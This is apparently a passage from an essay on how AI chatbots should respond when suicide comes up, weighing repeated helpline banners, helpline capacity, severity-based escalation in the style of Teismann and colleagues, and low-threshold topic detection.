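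The objection is much stronger against messages that interrupt than against a link in a menu. Users soon dismiss a banner without reading it if it returns after every dark joke. Anthropic hides its banner for about two hours after a user sees it, so a novelist who spends eight hours on a chapter about suicide might see it four times rather than after every message. Even four may be too many if the novelist has dismissed the first three. The Koko and Dutch trials followed people for hours at most, so they didn't measure how users react to the same offer after weeks.

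A universal offer can also overload the people who provide the help. Turner and colleagues describe a large Australian mental health service that gave the same program of care to patients of any risk category who came in after a suicide attempt or in a suicidal crisis. Patients in the program were 35% less likely to return after another attempt. But as more patients entered it, staff could no longer complete every part of the care. Software can show a phone number to a billion people at almost no cost, but someone has to answer the calls. If one in 10,000 of them called each week, helplines would receive 100,000 more calls a week. A company that wants to promote helplines this widely should help pay for them.

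### When the same reply isn't enough

A uniform reply would fail someone in immediate danger. A user who says they intend to die tonight needs a different response from one writing an essay about suicide rates. Universal precautions can allow for this if they serve as a minimum, with more help for users who say they are in greater danger.

In what Teismann and colleagues call a severity-based approach, clinicians decide how much care to give without a forecast. They ask how often suicidal thoughts come, how strong and controllable the thoughts are, and whether the person has a plan or intends to act. The more serious the answers, the more care the person receives. The justification, much as with chest pain, is a value judgment that nobody should ignore a plausible threat to life, even if its probability is unknown.

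This approach works well for deciding what a chatbot should say. The chatbot can ask more questions, urge the user to call the emergency services and help them contact someone who can be with them. But Teismann and colleagues concede that most severely suicidal patients will not die in the near future, and that some who do die will have seemed less severely suicidal. Severity alone therefore can't justify drastic steps such as involuntary hospitalization. For those steps, Teismann and colleagues turn to a test of whether the patient can still make decisions, which requires understanding the situation, seeing how it applies to them, weighing the options and expressing a choice. Clinicians disagree about how to judge this even face to face, so a chatbot company has little basis for judging it from text.

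### Detecting a topic

A universal design that asks a question whenever suicide comes up still needs software to detect the subject. This is easier than detecting a crisis because the subject is in the text, and the software doesn't have to infer the writer's state of mind or future. Flagging song lyrics about suicide then counts as a correct result, as flagging fiction does for Anthropic's banner.

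Mistakes also do less harm. If the software wrongly flags a message as mentioning suicide, the user answers one unnecessary question. If it misses a real mention, the user isn't asked the question, but the helpline link, the safety plan and the limits on method information are still in place. The company can therefore set a low threshold and accept many false alarms, as long as the question is easy to answer and the chatbot then continues with the user's request.

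Topic detection misses people who never raise the subject, or who disguise it, like the Ash user who wrote in code. Only help that appears without a trigger can reach them. A company could measure how much this matters by showing a permanent helpline link to a randomly chosen half of its users and counting how many people open it even though the detector has never flagged them.
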